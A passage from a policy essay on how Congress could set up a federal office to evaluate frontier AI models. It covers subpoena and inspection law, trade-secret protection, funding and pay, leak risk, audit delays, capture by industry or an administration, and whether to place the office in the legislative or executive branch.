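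A congressional committee can subpoena a private company if the information serves a legislative purpose. But the company can bargain over the terms for months, and Congress usually needs the courts or the Justice Department to enforce a subpoena. A federal agency can issue subpoenas only if a statute allows it. Courts then mainly check whether the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. The Supreme Court set out this lenient test in 1950.

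Subpoenas work best for obtaining records that already exist, and work poorly for making a company run a new experiment or give outsiders continuous use of an unreleased model. An AI law would have to provide for such experiments and access separately, and specify how much computing power the evaluators could use.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, is another possible legal basis. President Biden relied on it for the reporting rules in his 2023 order. His Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law meant for securing military supplies. The Act's powers to collect information also lapse unless Congress renews them, and it restricts the publication of confidential business information, so an office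 that had to publish its findings would need a firmer legal basis.

Developers can't refuse a lawful demand just because the records contain trade secrets, but the government must protect what it receives. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime. In 1984 the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's secret data as property. It held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data the company had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. Congress should therefore decide in advance which results an AI office will publish.

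The Constitution also limits inspections. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, although they can get one without evidence of a violation. The court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, but in 2015 it refused to include hotels. It has not decided whether AI development qualifies.

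The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would raise this question most directly, because they would be government staff working inside private companies. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting a company challenge a demand before a judge or another neutral official. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act could also make access a condition of approval, much as a bank accepts examiners in return for its charter. Private verifiers might not avoid the problem, because constitutional limits can apply to a private firm that searches on the government's behalf.

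### Pay, leaks and delay

Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. The June draft of the federal bill would have let CAISI pay technical experts more and given it $100 million a year for three years. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July version dropped both provisions. That version created the regulator in one line of the definitions but still required it to write several sets of complicated rules within 180 days.

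The office would be easy to fund. If five developers shared the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year. The July bill's strictest duties apply only to developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the levy would add at most 0.6% to their spending. Half of the $100 million would pay for 100 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, and the other half could pay for computing power. AISI's recruitment suggests that some researchers would also accept lower pay in return for access to several companies' models.

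Leaks are a more serious objection, because an office that held several developers' models and research plans would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The government has lost sensitive files before, as in the breaches that led to NBIS. The best reply is to leave most of the material with the developers. Evaluators could work on each developer's own systems and take away only their results, though they would then need protection against the developer altering the evidence or watching how they test.

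Developers also worry about delay and the burden of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". If five developers each released four major models a year and every review took seven weeks, like METR's review of Anthropic's report in the spring, an office would need about three teams working all year. It would also need some spare capacity, because competing developers often release models within days of each other.

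A legal deadline would limit the delay but could make the review ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let developers release them if CAISI missed the deadline. An administration could weaken the requirement by understaffing CAISI. A better rule would give the office a short extension if it could show that the developer had supplied data late or that early results were alarming.

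Some duplication of private audits is deliberate, because a second opinion that relies entirely on the first adds little. But the government doesn't have to repeat every examination. If it repeats a random fifth of them, a verifier that softens one report has an 80% chance that the report won't be re-examined, but one that softens ten has only an 11% chance that none of them will be (0.8¹⁰).

### Capture by industry or by an administration

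An AI office would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it examines, and some would hope to return to them. ARI proposes rotating the examiners and restricting moves between the office and the developers. Long bans could leave the office with few qualified applicants, so a shorter ban combined with public disclosure of financial interests may work better. Random second examinations would also help, because they can expose a lenient examiner whatever the motive.

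An administration can also capture the office. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary choose the new regulator without Senate confirmation, even though the President nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would likewise have let the Commerce Department choose the center's director. A head chosen this way might be lenient with a company the President favoured, or find a reason to block a model from one he disliked.

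That danger already exists. Executive Order 14409 makes pre-release testing voluntary, but ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises the administration's current approach. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect developers as well as the public. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The July FRONTIER bill would have let a provisional order last 45 days, but the developer could have asked for a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order.

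### Where to put the office

A legislative office, like GAO or CBO, would be the hardest for an administration to control. Congress could give its head a long fixed term, and the office would have no duty to promote the AI industry. But it could not block a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that officials appointed by Congress can gather information but cannot enforce the law. Congress would also have to give the office a new right to companies' records, since GAO's existing powers are mostly limited to the government's own files and contracts.

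An executive office could test models, demand changes and stop a release. But the President could control it more easily, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful regulator from dismissal. Under the two rulings, an official who can block a model usually can't have the Comptroller General's kind of independence, so Congress would usually have to choose between that power and that independence if it wants a single office.

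Licensed private auditors could grow faster than a government office and pay market salaries. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing them would let methods change without Congress having to write technical standards into law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that the government can't simply pay CAISI to run the necessary tests, "because the tests don't exist yet". The lack of tests is a good reason to encourage many groups to develop them, but a weaker reason to leave the final judgement to those groups. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. ARI adds that no healthy market for private verification exists yet.

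The best arrangement would probably have separate bodies estimate the risks and decide how to act on them. A small legislative office would publish its own estimates of the most important risks, while an executive regulator would obtain the evidence and decide whether to block a model. Private auditors could handle routine checks under the regulator's supervision. The July FRONTIER bill included a modest step in this direction, an annual GAO report on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Congress could extend that duty to the risk estimates and require the Commerce Secretary to respond to GAO in writing.
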